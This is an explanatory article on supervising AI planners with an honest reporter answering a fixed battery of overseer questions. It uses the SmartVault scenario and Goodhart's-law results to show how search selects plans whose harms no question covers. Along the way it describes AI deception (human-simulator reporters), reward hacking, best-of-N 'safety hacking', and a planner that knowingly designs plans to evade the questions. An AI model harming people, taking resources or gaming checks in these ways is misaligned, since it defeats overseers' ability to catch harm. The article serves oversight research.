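# Optimizing AI plans against a fixed set of overseer questions

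## Checking a plan by asking honest questions

One proposed way to supervise an AI system whose plans people cannot understand is to ask about each plan's consequences before anyone carries it out. A *planner* searches over possible plans and proposes the one that scores best. A *predictor*, which is a learned model of the world, predicts the plan's consequences, and a *reporter* answers questions using the information in the predictor. An *overseer*, either one person or a group, reads the answers and decides whether the plan may go ahead. A planner may compare thousands of plans, too many for a person to question one by one, so the overseer writes a fixed set of questions, called the *battery*, in advance.

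The arrangement can fail if the reporter lies, but it can also fail when every answer is true, because a planner that searches hard for plans with good answers may settle on plans whose harms none of the questions cover.

### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), imagined a system of this kind guarding a diamond. Their SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators, which an AI operates because its owners do not know how to combine the actuators to stop a clever robber. The predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera will show next. People judge how good such videos look, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for the action sequence whose predicted video looks best. This can be pictured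 as a brute-force search that tries one sequence after another. A realistic system would use learned shortcuts, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu think these would not change the basic picture.

The weakness is that people judge the video rather than the room. An action sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can produce the same reassuring footage as one that keeps the robber out. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues were unwilling to rely on them, partly because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat any number of sensors, and partly because it seems a bad sign if the owners must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

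Their alternative uses what the predictor has already computed about the tampering. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* someone has rigged the camera, its computation must account for the rigging somewhere. They proposed adding a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which shares that computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The overseer asks, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and rejects the plan if the answer is no, without needing to understand how the tampering worked.

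Training such a reporter is hard because developers can check its answers only in cases that people understand, and two very different reporters do equally well on those. The *direct translator* answers from the predictor's own model of events, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to fool the person, which is when the overseer most needs the truth. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

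### What counts as an honest answer

Under the report's standard for success, the model should answer a question Q with an answer A that it does not unambiguously know to be worse than some other answer A′. If the predictor wrongly expects the diamond to stay put, the reporter may say that it will. But the reporter may not answer "yes" when asked whether the diamond is still there if the predictor's own prediction depends on the diamond having gone. The modified model should also run about as fast as the original and predict about as well.

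They gave no formal definition of knowledge, but they listed four features that together make a case hard to dispute. The question concerns something concrete in the world, A and A′ differ greatly, the model understands how people use the words, and the model's successful predictions depend on the fact in question. The case where a thief replaces a diamond with a convincing fake has all four features.

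The standard also covers only "narrow" questions, meaning questions that already make sense to the person asking and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what was happening. In one of the report's examples, someone removes a chair at 7:05 and puts an identical one in its place. An AI that thinks in terms of physical fields, with no concept of a chair as a lasting object, would still be unambiguously wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. In another example, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven, but tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron to produce that number. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since the human has no more detailed model for the machines to violate. They accepted that some important events would be beyond human understanding, so that nobody could ask about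 them, but argued that narrow answers may still be enough for safety.

Both parts of the standard apply to answers that somebody has asked for. Neither obliges the reporter to volunteer anything.

### Granting honesty

Training may not be able to secure even this much. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy of a certain broad kind is guaranteed to produce an honest agent. The proof assumes that developers give feedback on behavior alone, that training does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in the training situations over the others, and that the evaluator who scores the answers makes no mistakes in training but would make some in a situation outside it. Training may then produce an "evaluation simulator", an agent that says what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes during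 training and their pattern is learnable, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest. The proofs assume that humans and AI describe the world with the same variables, so they do not cover the mismatch that worried ARC. They also do not estimate how likely honesty is, and they do not rule out methods that look inside the model or favor honest agents in some other way.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about a different approach, which they describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train a predictor only to approximate the probabilities that a fixed body of evidence supports, so that the consequences of its answers never affect its training. They prove that such training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous predictors are to begin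 with. The bound does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic predictors of this type. The two claims are compatible, since a low probability of failure does not rule failure out.

Suppose one of these efforts succeeds and the overseer gets an honest reporter. This assumption is generous, but it isolates a second problem, the choice of questions. Suppose the SmartVault's battery has only one question, whether the diamond is still there, and a candidate plan keeps the diamond on its pedestal by pumping the air out of the room while a guard is inside. The reporter truthfully answers yes. It would also have truthfully said that the guard will die if anyone had asked. The guard's death is an *unasked harm*, a bad consequence of a plan that no question in the battery would reveal.

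### The vetting loop

With an honest reporter in place, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. The planner generates a candidate plan and scores it for how well it does the task.
2. The predictor works out what would follow from carrying it out.
3. The reporter answers every question in the battery from the predictor's picture of those consequences.
4. The overseer, or a program applying the overseer's rule, discards the plan if any answer is unacceptable.
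5. After N candidates, the planner puts forward the highest-scoring plan among those that passed.

The loop returns the plan a with the highest score s(a) among those whose answers to the questions q₁, …, qₖ are all acceptable. A consequence can affect which plan is returned only by changing the score or one of the k answers. The guard's death changes neither, so a plan that kills the guard ties with an equally effective plan that spares the guard. If killing the guard by removing the air protects the diamond slightly better, the loop returns that plan. The number N is the simplest measure of *search strength*, or how hard the planner optimizes.

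Current proposals contain much of this loop. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold, a program wrapped around the predictor, that receives a goal and develops a plan, such as deploying a software patch. Before the patch goes out, the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the same design, the predictor estimates the probability that a proposed action will do harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate crosses a threshold. The system would also raise a warning where harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals, which covers much more than whether a diamond has moved. The 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues compares the odds of harm from acting with the odds from abstaining, and withholds the output if the difference is too large.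 Its guardrail predicts the probability of *specific* harms, which someone still has to specify.

How much strain all this puts on the battery depends on what happens to the verdict.

The mildest case is a single check on a finished plan. The planner chooses the plan on other grounds, the overseer asks the fixed set of questions about it once, and a plan that fails is not carried out. Harms that the questions don't cover will still get through, but only about as often as they occur in the planner's proposals, because nobody selected the plan for its good answers. This no longer holds if the overseer sends each rejected plan back and the planner tries again until one passes, since a hundred single checks then amount to a search over a hundred candidates. Bengio and colleagues allow the system to switch to a safe fallback policy instead when an output is blocked.

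The verdict can also serve as a filter inside the search, as it does in the SmartVault. The planner generates many candidate plans, and the filter removes those with bad answers. This favors plans whose harms the questions don't cover, even if the planner doesn't know the questions or intend to get around them. The size of this effect depends on how common each kind of plan is among the candidates.

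Finally, developers can use the verdict as a training signal, which changes the planner itself. Christiano and colleagues noted that a reward built with the help of honest answers could either guide a search or train a model directly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. After enough training, the planner tends to produce plans that pass on the first attempt. An overseer who sees one plan with one clean set of answers may then think the plan was checked only once, but much of the selection happened during training, and N for that plan no longer measures it.

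### Goodhart's law

When the verdict filters a search or trains a planner, passing the battery becomes a target. A measure that tracks what people want under ordinary conditions, called a *proxy*, tends to stop tracking it when someone optimizes the measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this original version. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, according to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a reference entry for researchers.

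*Embedded Agency* gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. The coach will get tall players who are not the best players, because height and skill are only loosely related. It also describes a more worrying form of Goodhart's law, in which optimization pushes into a range where the proxy and the goal are no longer related at all. Developers of language models encounter the problem in training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward goes with real quality at first, but in unfamiliar territory superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score.

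El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, in particular on how often that discrepancy takes extreme values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the distinction to general-purpose AI, where the objective developers can write down is at best a proxy for the one they have in mind.

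When an honest reporter answers a fixed set of questions about a plan, the proxy is "every answer is acceptable" and the goal is a plan without serious harm. This differs slightly from many familiar examples of Goodhart's law, in which the measurement itself becomes less accurate, as when a school raises its test scores by coaching pupils for the test. Here each answer stays as accurate as it was before the search began, but a full set of acceptable answers becomes weaker evidence that the plan is safe.

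The 2021 report explicitly excluded this problem. Its list of out-of-scope topics included "searching for milder forms of optimization or thinking about Goodharting", along with the complexity of human values and the incentives of powerful optimizers. Christiano and colleagues expected some of these problems to come up again on the way to a solution, and thought it more productive to start with honesty. But they also hoped that a solution would help them construct a reward signal they "would be happy for an AI to maximize". Whether any such signal could withstand that much optimization depends on the questions as well as on the honesty of the answers.

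## How search favors plans with unasked harms

The overseer's questions remove every plan with a harm that any of them reveals. Most of the remaining plans are harmless, but a few have unasked harms. How often the planner proposes one of these depends on how rare they are, how well they score on the task, and how many of the remaining plans the planner compares.

### The chance that the winner is harmful

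Let ε be the share of survivors that carry an unasked harm, and let N be the number of survivors compared. (If only half of all candidates pass the battery, the planner has to generate about 2N of them.) Assume that the planner generates each plan independently. Write F₀(s) for the chance that a harmless plan scores below s, F₁(s) for the same chance for a harmful plan, and f₀ and f₁ for the matching probability densities. A randomly chosen survivor then scores below s with probability

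H(s) = (1 − ε)F₀(s) + εF₁(s).

A given plan wins as a harmful plan with score s if it is harmful, scores s, and beats the other N − 1 survivors. Adding this up over all scores and all N plans gives the chance that the winner is harmful:

P(N) = N ε ∫ f₁(s) H(s)^(N−1) ds.

The battery raises ε a little because it removes plans with harms that the questions catch and keeps plans with only unasked harms. If 10,000 candidates include 1,000 of the first kind and 9 of the second, removing the 1,000 raises the share of plans with only unasked harms from 0.09% to 0.1%. Almost all of the effect comes from the ranking that follows.

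In this example, ε = 0.001, so one survivor in 1,000 carries an unasked harm. Assuming that scores within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for harmless plans and 3 for harmful ones, the formula gives the figures in the third column below.

| Survivors compared (N) | Harmful plans expected among them | Winner harmful, if harmful plans average 3 | Winner harmful, if harmful plans average 0 |
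|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

At N = 1,000, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one harmful plan is present. The best harmless plan typically scores about 3.2, and a lone harmful plan outscores all 999 harmless ones about 41% of the time. Because there are sometimes two or three harmful plans, the average chance that one scores highest when any are present is 53%. A harmful plan therefore scores highest in about 33% of all runs (63% × 53%). At N = 1,000,000, the best harmless plan typically scores about 4.8, but there are around 1,000 harmful plans, and the best of those scores about 6.2. A harmless plan scores highest in roughly one run in a thousand.

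In this example, the higher the winning plan's score, the more likely the plan is to be harmful. At any score s, the odds that a plan is harmful are ε/(1 − ε) times f₁(s)/f₀(s), which here comes to e^(3s − 4.5)/999. The odds reach one to one at a score of about 3.8, so a plan that passed the battery is probably harmless below that score and probably harmful above it.

Without the advantage, harmful and harmless plans have the same score distribution F with density f. The formula becomes ε times the integral of N f(s) F(s)^(N−1). The integrand is the density of the highest of N scores, so it integrates to 1 and P(N) = ε. The risk stays at 0.1% even in a search through a million plans, because a harmful plan is as likely as any other to score highest.

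The result also depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If harmful plans average 1 instead of 3, the winning plan at N = 1,000,000 is harmful only about 8% of the time, and the search would need roughly ten trillion plans to reach even odds. So the argument requires both that some harms get past the questions and that those harms help a plan score higher.

### When harm helps a plan to score

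Causing harm often helps a plan score higher. A factory that dumps its waste in a river has lower costs than one that treats it, and a building project that skips an inspection finishes sooner. In the SmartVault, sealing every exit may stop a robber more reliably than leaving a way out for visitors. Such plans either shift the burden onto people left out of the score or save the effort of avoiding harm. Taking extra money, computing power or access also helps with many tasks, regardless of how it affects the people who had them before.

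Other harms come from clumsiness. A plan that floods the vault by accident will probably damage the diamond too, and a longer search would reject it for its low score. In such cases, more search makes the chosen plan safer. The second premise also fails if the harm already lowers the score, or if the safe way of doing the task happens to be the easiest.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyzed a procedure very close to this one. A language model writes N responses, a safety model filters them, and the response with the highest reward score wins. They call it "safety hacking" when the winner passes the filter but is unsafe. Their filter lets unsafe responses through by mistake, while an honest reporter lets harmful plans through because nobody asked about the harm. In both cases, the selection that follows depends only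 on what got through and how it scores. They prove upper and lower bounds on the risk of safety hacking for any finite N. If each draw has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe response that passes the filter and outscores every safe one, the risk is at least about 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. They also show that a filter can have an arbitrarily small average error and still make safety hacking very likely when N is large enough.

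Wachi and colleagues tested the second premise fairly directly in an experiment with real models. For each of 714 prompts, most of them requests for something harmful, they drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier to decide which were unsafe. When a reward model called Beaver ranked the responses that passed the filter, the share of top-ranked responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. When they used another reward model, Skywork, and kept everything else the same, the share fell to 6.8%. Under either reward model, only 1.6% of cases at N = 256 had no safe response left after filtering, so the difference came from how often each model ranked an unsafe response first when a safe one was available.

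The rise with Beaver is modest, and the fall with Skywork shows that selection can work in the overseer's favor. The direction of the change depends on both the score and the questions, so an overseer who improves only the questions may leave part of the problem unsolved.

### How the tails decide the outcome

Harmful plans can win even without a higher average score. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada studied how a reward model picks the best of N answers to problems with a definite right answer. If the scores of right and wrong answers both follow normal distributions, the group with the larger spread wins as N goes to infinity, whatever its average. The averages decide the winner only when the spreads are equal, and neither group gains an advantage if the distributions are identical.

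This allows for an unpleasant reversal. If wrong answers have a lower average but a larger spread, search helps at first and then starts to hurt, at a number of answers that Yano and colleagues put at roughly

N* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)).

Wachi and colleagues built a similar example. Unsafe responses scored 0.2 on average and safe ones 0.8, but the unsafe scores had five times the spread. The highest-scoring of N responses was unsafe 2.3% of the time at N = 1 and 99.96% of the time at N = 8,192.

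In more general work on Goodhart's law, the measure M is the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. For the battery, M is the score of a plan that passed, G is that score minus any unasked damage, and ξ is the damage. What happens to G when somebody selects for very high M depends largely on the tail of ξ, meaning how often ξ takes extreme values. A normal distribution has a light tail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution, so the most likely explanation for a very large M is usually a huge discrepancy and an ordinary G.

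When the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal, several results agree that the effect of selecting harder depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that selecting for extreme values of the measure makes the goal arbitrarily good if the discrepancy has a sufficiently light tail and the goal has no upper limit. If the tail is sufficiently heavy, the expected goal ends up no better than with no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find an intermediate case, which is their weak form of Goodhart's law. When the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, selecting harder stops improving the goal past a certain point. In their strong form, the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated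 among the top values. They warn that a measure with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal may become counterproductive when selection is stricter than the top 14%.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a *benign* case, in which M stops being informative about G among the top values but G still rises toward its maximum. They define the weak case as one where the expected goal stays below its maximum, and the strong case as one where it falls to its minimum, which makes "strong" a stricter label than in the 2024 paper.

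The independence assumption cannot hold for unasked harms, because the discrepancy is the damage, and more damage means less of what the overseer wants. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow for such dependence and still get the benign case when the goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. But with variances a for the goal and b for the discrepancy, and covariance c, the expected goal grows in proportion to (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If the damage varies more than the goal and is strongly negatively correlated with it, a + c is negative and selection drives the goal down without limit, even though every tail is light. They also give an example in which the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, large discrepancies go with small values of the goal, and the goal falls to its minimum.

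In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for goals with an upper limit. If errors are independent and normal, the best of N keeps improving as N grows. But if normal errors vary most where true quality is low, the selected option can be worse than a random pick.

Results about the limit can also understate the danger. Suppose an unasked harm in the worked example subtracts 100 points from a plan's value. The winning plan's expected value, including this loss, rises from about −0.1 at N = 1 to about 0.65 at N = 10, then falls to −4 at N = 100 and −94 at N = 1,000,000. Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions nevertheless count this as no Goodhart effect. Scores have no ceiling, so they eventually make up for any fixed loss. Nearly all of the very top plans are also harmful, so the higher-scoring of two is again the better one. But the number of plans the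 planner would have to compare to make up for the 100 points has more than 2,000 digits.

Evidence suggests that real reward models fail less severely under optimization than the theory allows. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, though they doubt that the errors are independent of quality. Across several reward models and kinds of task, Gui and colleagues found few cases where a larger N made the chosen answer worse, all in code generation. These scores are for written answers, and a plan carried out in the world has more ways to do unmeasured damage.

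An overseer also can't rule out trouble by testing at a small N. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under their assumptions, a bounded true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses direction exactly once. Gui and colleagues allow for more reversals if the relation between score and true quality has more than one. They also show that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores stays almost invisible until N approaches 1/δ. An overseer who tried the worked example with N = 10 would see a harmful plan win less than once in a hundred runs.

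### The four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a measure breaks its link with the goal. In the *regressional* kind, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it. In the *extremal* kind, very high values of the measure occur in conditions where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds, just as a rule relating wind speed to height fails above a certain layer of the atmosphere. In the *causal* kind, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades. In the *adversarial* kind, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

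The selection effect comes from what honest answers leave out. It resembles a regressional effect, but the usual regressional model adds random error to a measurement, and honest answers contain no such error. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an "ignored additional cause", in which the goal depends on several factors but the measure relates to only some of them. They expect a worse regressional effect if the missing factor behaves like the noise already assumed, and an extremal effect otherwise. The worked example is closer to extremal, since passing the battery is good evidence of safety below a score of 3.8 and poor evidence above it.

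*Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's earlier essay on the same four mechanisms, calls regressional Goodhart the most benign because the option with the highest measured value is still the best bet, even if it disappoints. But when an unasked harm is severe, the overseer does better to choose a plan with a middling score than the one with the highest.

Causal Goodhart does not arise in the simplest version of the loop, where the planner only chooses among finished plans. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, it goes away when somebody only picks among existing possibilities by their measured value. It comes back if the planner edits a rejected plan to change one answer. For example, if the revised plan disconnects the alarm, the reporter can truthfully say that the alarm will not sound.

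*Embedded Agency* argues that adversarial Goodhart can arise without an outside enemy, because a search through a large and rich enough space will find plans that are themselves adversarial strategies. In an example from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a complicated search for a way to reach Mars may return a plan to build a superintelligence that gets there and also kills the person who asked. *Embedded Agency* predicts that the kinds of Goodhart will appear in roughly this order as optimization increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says its experiments probably did not capture adversarial effects, because the models of the time were too weak, and advises caution in extrapolating from the results.

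*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that its "regressional" category does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection has some force here, because ordinary regression makes the top-scoring plan somewhat less good than it looked, whereas an unasked harm can make it worse than a plan picked at random.

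### Whether the planner has to intend harm

The formula for P(N) doesn't include what the planner wants, so search can favor plans that harm the guard in the SmartVault even if the planner is only indifferent to the guard. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that a powerful agent neutrally optimizing a proxy will in effect look for places where the proxy overstates the true value.

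Some writers go further and locate the danger in the plans themselves. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an essay written as a dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth, describes a hypothetical honest AI that only lists plans for curing cancer. Wentworth's side of the dialogue holds that most plans that would work involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring them are unfriendly to human values, because those values are complex and take a lot of information to specify. Inspecting the plans might not help, since the reader may not recognize the unfriendly ones and would have to go through a great many to find a good one. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a stronger claim. It says that a plan chosen at random from all possible plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological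 goal would very probably kill everyone if carried out. In the terms used above, ε would be close to 1 for such goals, and the planner would hardly need to search among the plans that work to find a harmful one.

A commenter on the dialogue objected that the argument has the same structure whatever the task. It clearly fails if "cure cancer" is replaced with "beat a chess grandmaster", and the commenter guessed that it probably also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in pure mathematics. The commenter was willing to accept the argument for taking over the galaxy, but asked what puts curing cancer on the dangerous side. One reply was that danger depends on how hard the task is and how entangled it is with the real world. The commenter accepted this but asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times as much. Another participant conceded that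 nobody knows the exact threshold.

Treating plans as random draws raises a related doubt. In the LessWrong discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a commenter pointed out that training favors simple neural networks rather than sampling evenly from all those that would do well, but said it was unclear how much this mattered to the argument. Something similar presumably applies to plans. A planner that has learned from human examples will mostly propose the sort of thing people do, so its ε may be far smaller than a random draw from all working plans would suggest.

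These objections count against the claim that nearly every powerful plan is deadly. The selection effect requires only that some candidate plans are harmful and that these tend to score well. A chess program meets neither condition because it searches only over moves on a board, so ε is zero and P(N) is zero for every N. A planner that can propose actions in a building, a market or a hospital has no such guarantee, and a smaller ε only means that the search must run longer before harmful plans start to score highest.

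A planner that wanted to do harm and knew the battery could design its plans to avoid the questions, and most of its proposals might then carry an unasked harm. The overseer could encounter one even at N = 1, so keeping the search short would offer little protection.

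## Why pressure falls on whatever no question mentions

Search favors plans with harms that no question covers only if those harms raise a plan's score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general reason to expect that they will. Improving whatever the score measures takes resources, and a planner loses no points by taking them from things the score doesn't measure.

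### Trading away what the proxy leaves out

In their model, a state of the world s consists of L *attributes*. People want more of each one, so true value U(s) rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum level bᵢ. Resources are limited by the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so once the limit is reached, more of one means less of another.

The designers care about L attributes of the world but cannot list them all, so they give an AI system a proxy that depends on only J of them. The system then changes the world bit by bit to make the proxy as high as possible. The proxy measures those J attributes without error, so anything that goes wrong must come from the attributes it leaves out. This makes the setup a good match for an overseer with an honest reporter.

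Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their Theorem 1 that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute will be at its minimum. Suppose that one of them, k, were still above its minimum. The system could lower k slightly and spend the freed resource on a mentioned attribute j. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, because the proxy depends on j but not on k. So the process had not reached the proxy's maximum. This holds however much people care about k, because the proof does not use U.

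Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four may total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The designers score only revenue and engagement quality, because revenue is easy to measure while well-being is extremely hard to measure.

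For example, suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at (2, 4, 4, 8). The squares total 100, and the state has a value of 18. The table shows one route to the proxy's maximum, where the system brings revenue and quality to equal levels and cuts diversity and well-being in proportion.

| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy (first two) | True value (all four) |
|---|---|---|
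| 2, 4, 4, 8 | 6 | 18 |
| 5, 5, 3.16, 6.32 | 10 | 19.5 |
| 6, 6, 2.37, 4.73 | 12 | 19.1 |
| 6.5, 6.5, 1.76, 3.52 | 13 | 18.3 |
| 7, 7, 0.63, 1.26 | 14 | 15.9 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The best possible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20. Optimizing the proxy helps at first because revenue starts low and is easy to raise. The worst trade comes at the end, when the system gives up the last 1.9 units of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 units of revenue and quality. Designers who checked at a proxy score of 10 would have seen only improvement.

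Mentioning more attributes raises the final value, but slowly. Optimizing a proxy that adds up three of the four attributes gives a final value of 17.3, still below the starting value of 18. The result also depends on the starting point. Starting from (10, 0, 0, 0), which is worth 10, optimizing revenue and quality would raise the value to 14.1, because there would be no diversity or well-being to lose.

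### How bad the final state can be

The minimum of an attribute may be tolerable, so Theorem 1 alone is not alarming. In the example, the floor at zero limits the damage to about four points. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit.

Pushing the proxy to its maximum brings true value down to a given level u or below, whatever method the system uses to optimize, if two conditions hold. First, for any u, the states that are both feasible and worth at least u must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. A large enough change to the world in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough minimum that things can get very bad before it stops falling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if compactness fails, then for some u there is a proxy that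 a system can push to its maximum while true value keeps returning to u or above, however low the minimums are.

A two-attribute example shows what each condition contributes. Let x be output and y be safety, with x + y at most 10, and let the proxy be x alone. Suppose true value is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each additional unit of either attribute adds less value and each additional unit lost removes more. The state (5, 5) is worth almost 2. If safety cannot fall below 0, the system ends at (10, 0), worth about 1. If the minimum is −5, it ends at (15, −5), worth about −146, and if the minimum is −10, it ends at (20, −10), worth about −22,000.

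Suppose instead that true value is x + y. Each unit of safety lost yields a unit of output of equal value, so the final state is worth 10 however low the minimum is. Compactness fails here because the feasible states worth 10 form an unbounded line.

A summary in the Alignment Newsletter lists conditions that are together enough for compactness: each attribute's cost and benefit do not depend on the levels of the others, every unit of an attribute costs at least some fixed amount, and the benefit of further units shrinks toward zero. The last is a common assumption about most things people value. It is less certain that attributes have low minimums, because that depends on what a plan can damage. For example, a planner that controls only the doors of one building can do only limited harm, even if its overseer chooses the questions badly.

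Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, called the paper a nice formalization. In the same issue, Shah disliked the broader picture in which AI risk comes from systems that maximize the wrong reward function, but guessed that this dislike was a minority view. Shah's doubt is about whether future AI systems will be maximizers at all, so it has less force against the vetting loop, which ranks plans by score and returns the highest-scoring one.

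### From attributes to questions

In this model, a question in the battery acts as a proxy attribute if its answer adds to a plan's score, so the planner gains from every improvement in the answer. A question acts as a constraint if its answer only has to be acceptable. A constraint raises the minimum for one attribute but gives the planner no reason to exceed it.

Suppose the overseer of the recommendation system asks whether content diversity will be at least 3, and the score still covers only revenue and engagement quality. The best plan that passes is (6.75, 6.75, 3, 0), worth 16.5, which is better than the 14.1 reached without the question. But diversity still falls from 4 to 3, the minimum that passes, and well-being still drops to zero. Similarly, in the SmartVault, a question about whether anyone will die may let the planner choose a plan that injures the guard.

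The pressure comes from the task score. The pass/fail questions only restrict where the planner can find resources.

The model fits less well in assuming that every attribute competes with every other for the same resource. Many things no question mentions have nothing to do with the task. A plan to guard a diamond gains nothing from making the local school worse. Attributes can also support each other. Asking whether the guard will be able to breathe protects any visitors in the same room, whom no question mentions. When an attribute that is asked about supports one that isn't, Theorem 1's small trade may be impossible.

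The system in the model can also make any small trade, while the planner in the vetting loop chooses among N complete plans and can find only the trades those plans contain. Theorem 1 describes where a perfect search ends. A search through a few hundred ordinary plans may stop well before that, perhaps near the point in the table where true value is highest.

### The multitask model in economics

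Economists described a similar effect on human effort three decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favor of the basic skills that standardized exams cover.

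Their model of a homeowner and a building contractor shows how strong the pull can be. The contractor divides effort between t₁, spent on things nobody can measure, such as courtesy and attention to detail, and t₂, spent on finishing on time. The contractor's personal cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The homeowner values both but gets nothing of value from the job if t₁ is zero.

The contractor does not mind working up to a certain amount, so for a flat fee he will do that much work and is willing to divide it as the homeowner prefers. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, the contractor earns more for an hour spent on punctuality than for an hour spent on courtesy, so t₁, the time he spends on courtesy, falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this type is a flat fee with no bonus.

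The conclusion depends on the two kinds of effort competing. In the more general model, doing one task can make another easier. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, a bonus for test scores leads to more teaching of both, and the employer should offer a larger bonus than if the tasks were unrelated.

They also point out that employers can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one, and often do so where performance is hard to assess. A pass/fail question is a restriction of this kind. The flat fee is harder to copy because it relies on the contractor's willingness to do some unmeasured work without extra pay. A planner that only ranks plans by score lacks that willingness unless its developers have trained it to have it.

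Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, include this willingness in a version of the model for AI systems. They use a number λ between 0 and 1 for how much the evaluation drives the system's behavior, as opposed to goals it has adopted from its designers. If the designers give quality dimension i a weight of wᵢ and the evaluation gives it rᵢ, the system acts as if the weight were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ. When the evaluation misses a dimension, rᵢ is 0 and the weight is only (1 − λ)wᵢ.

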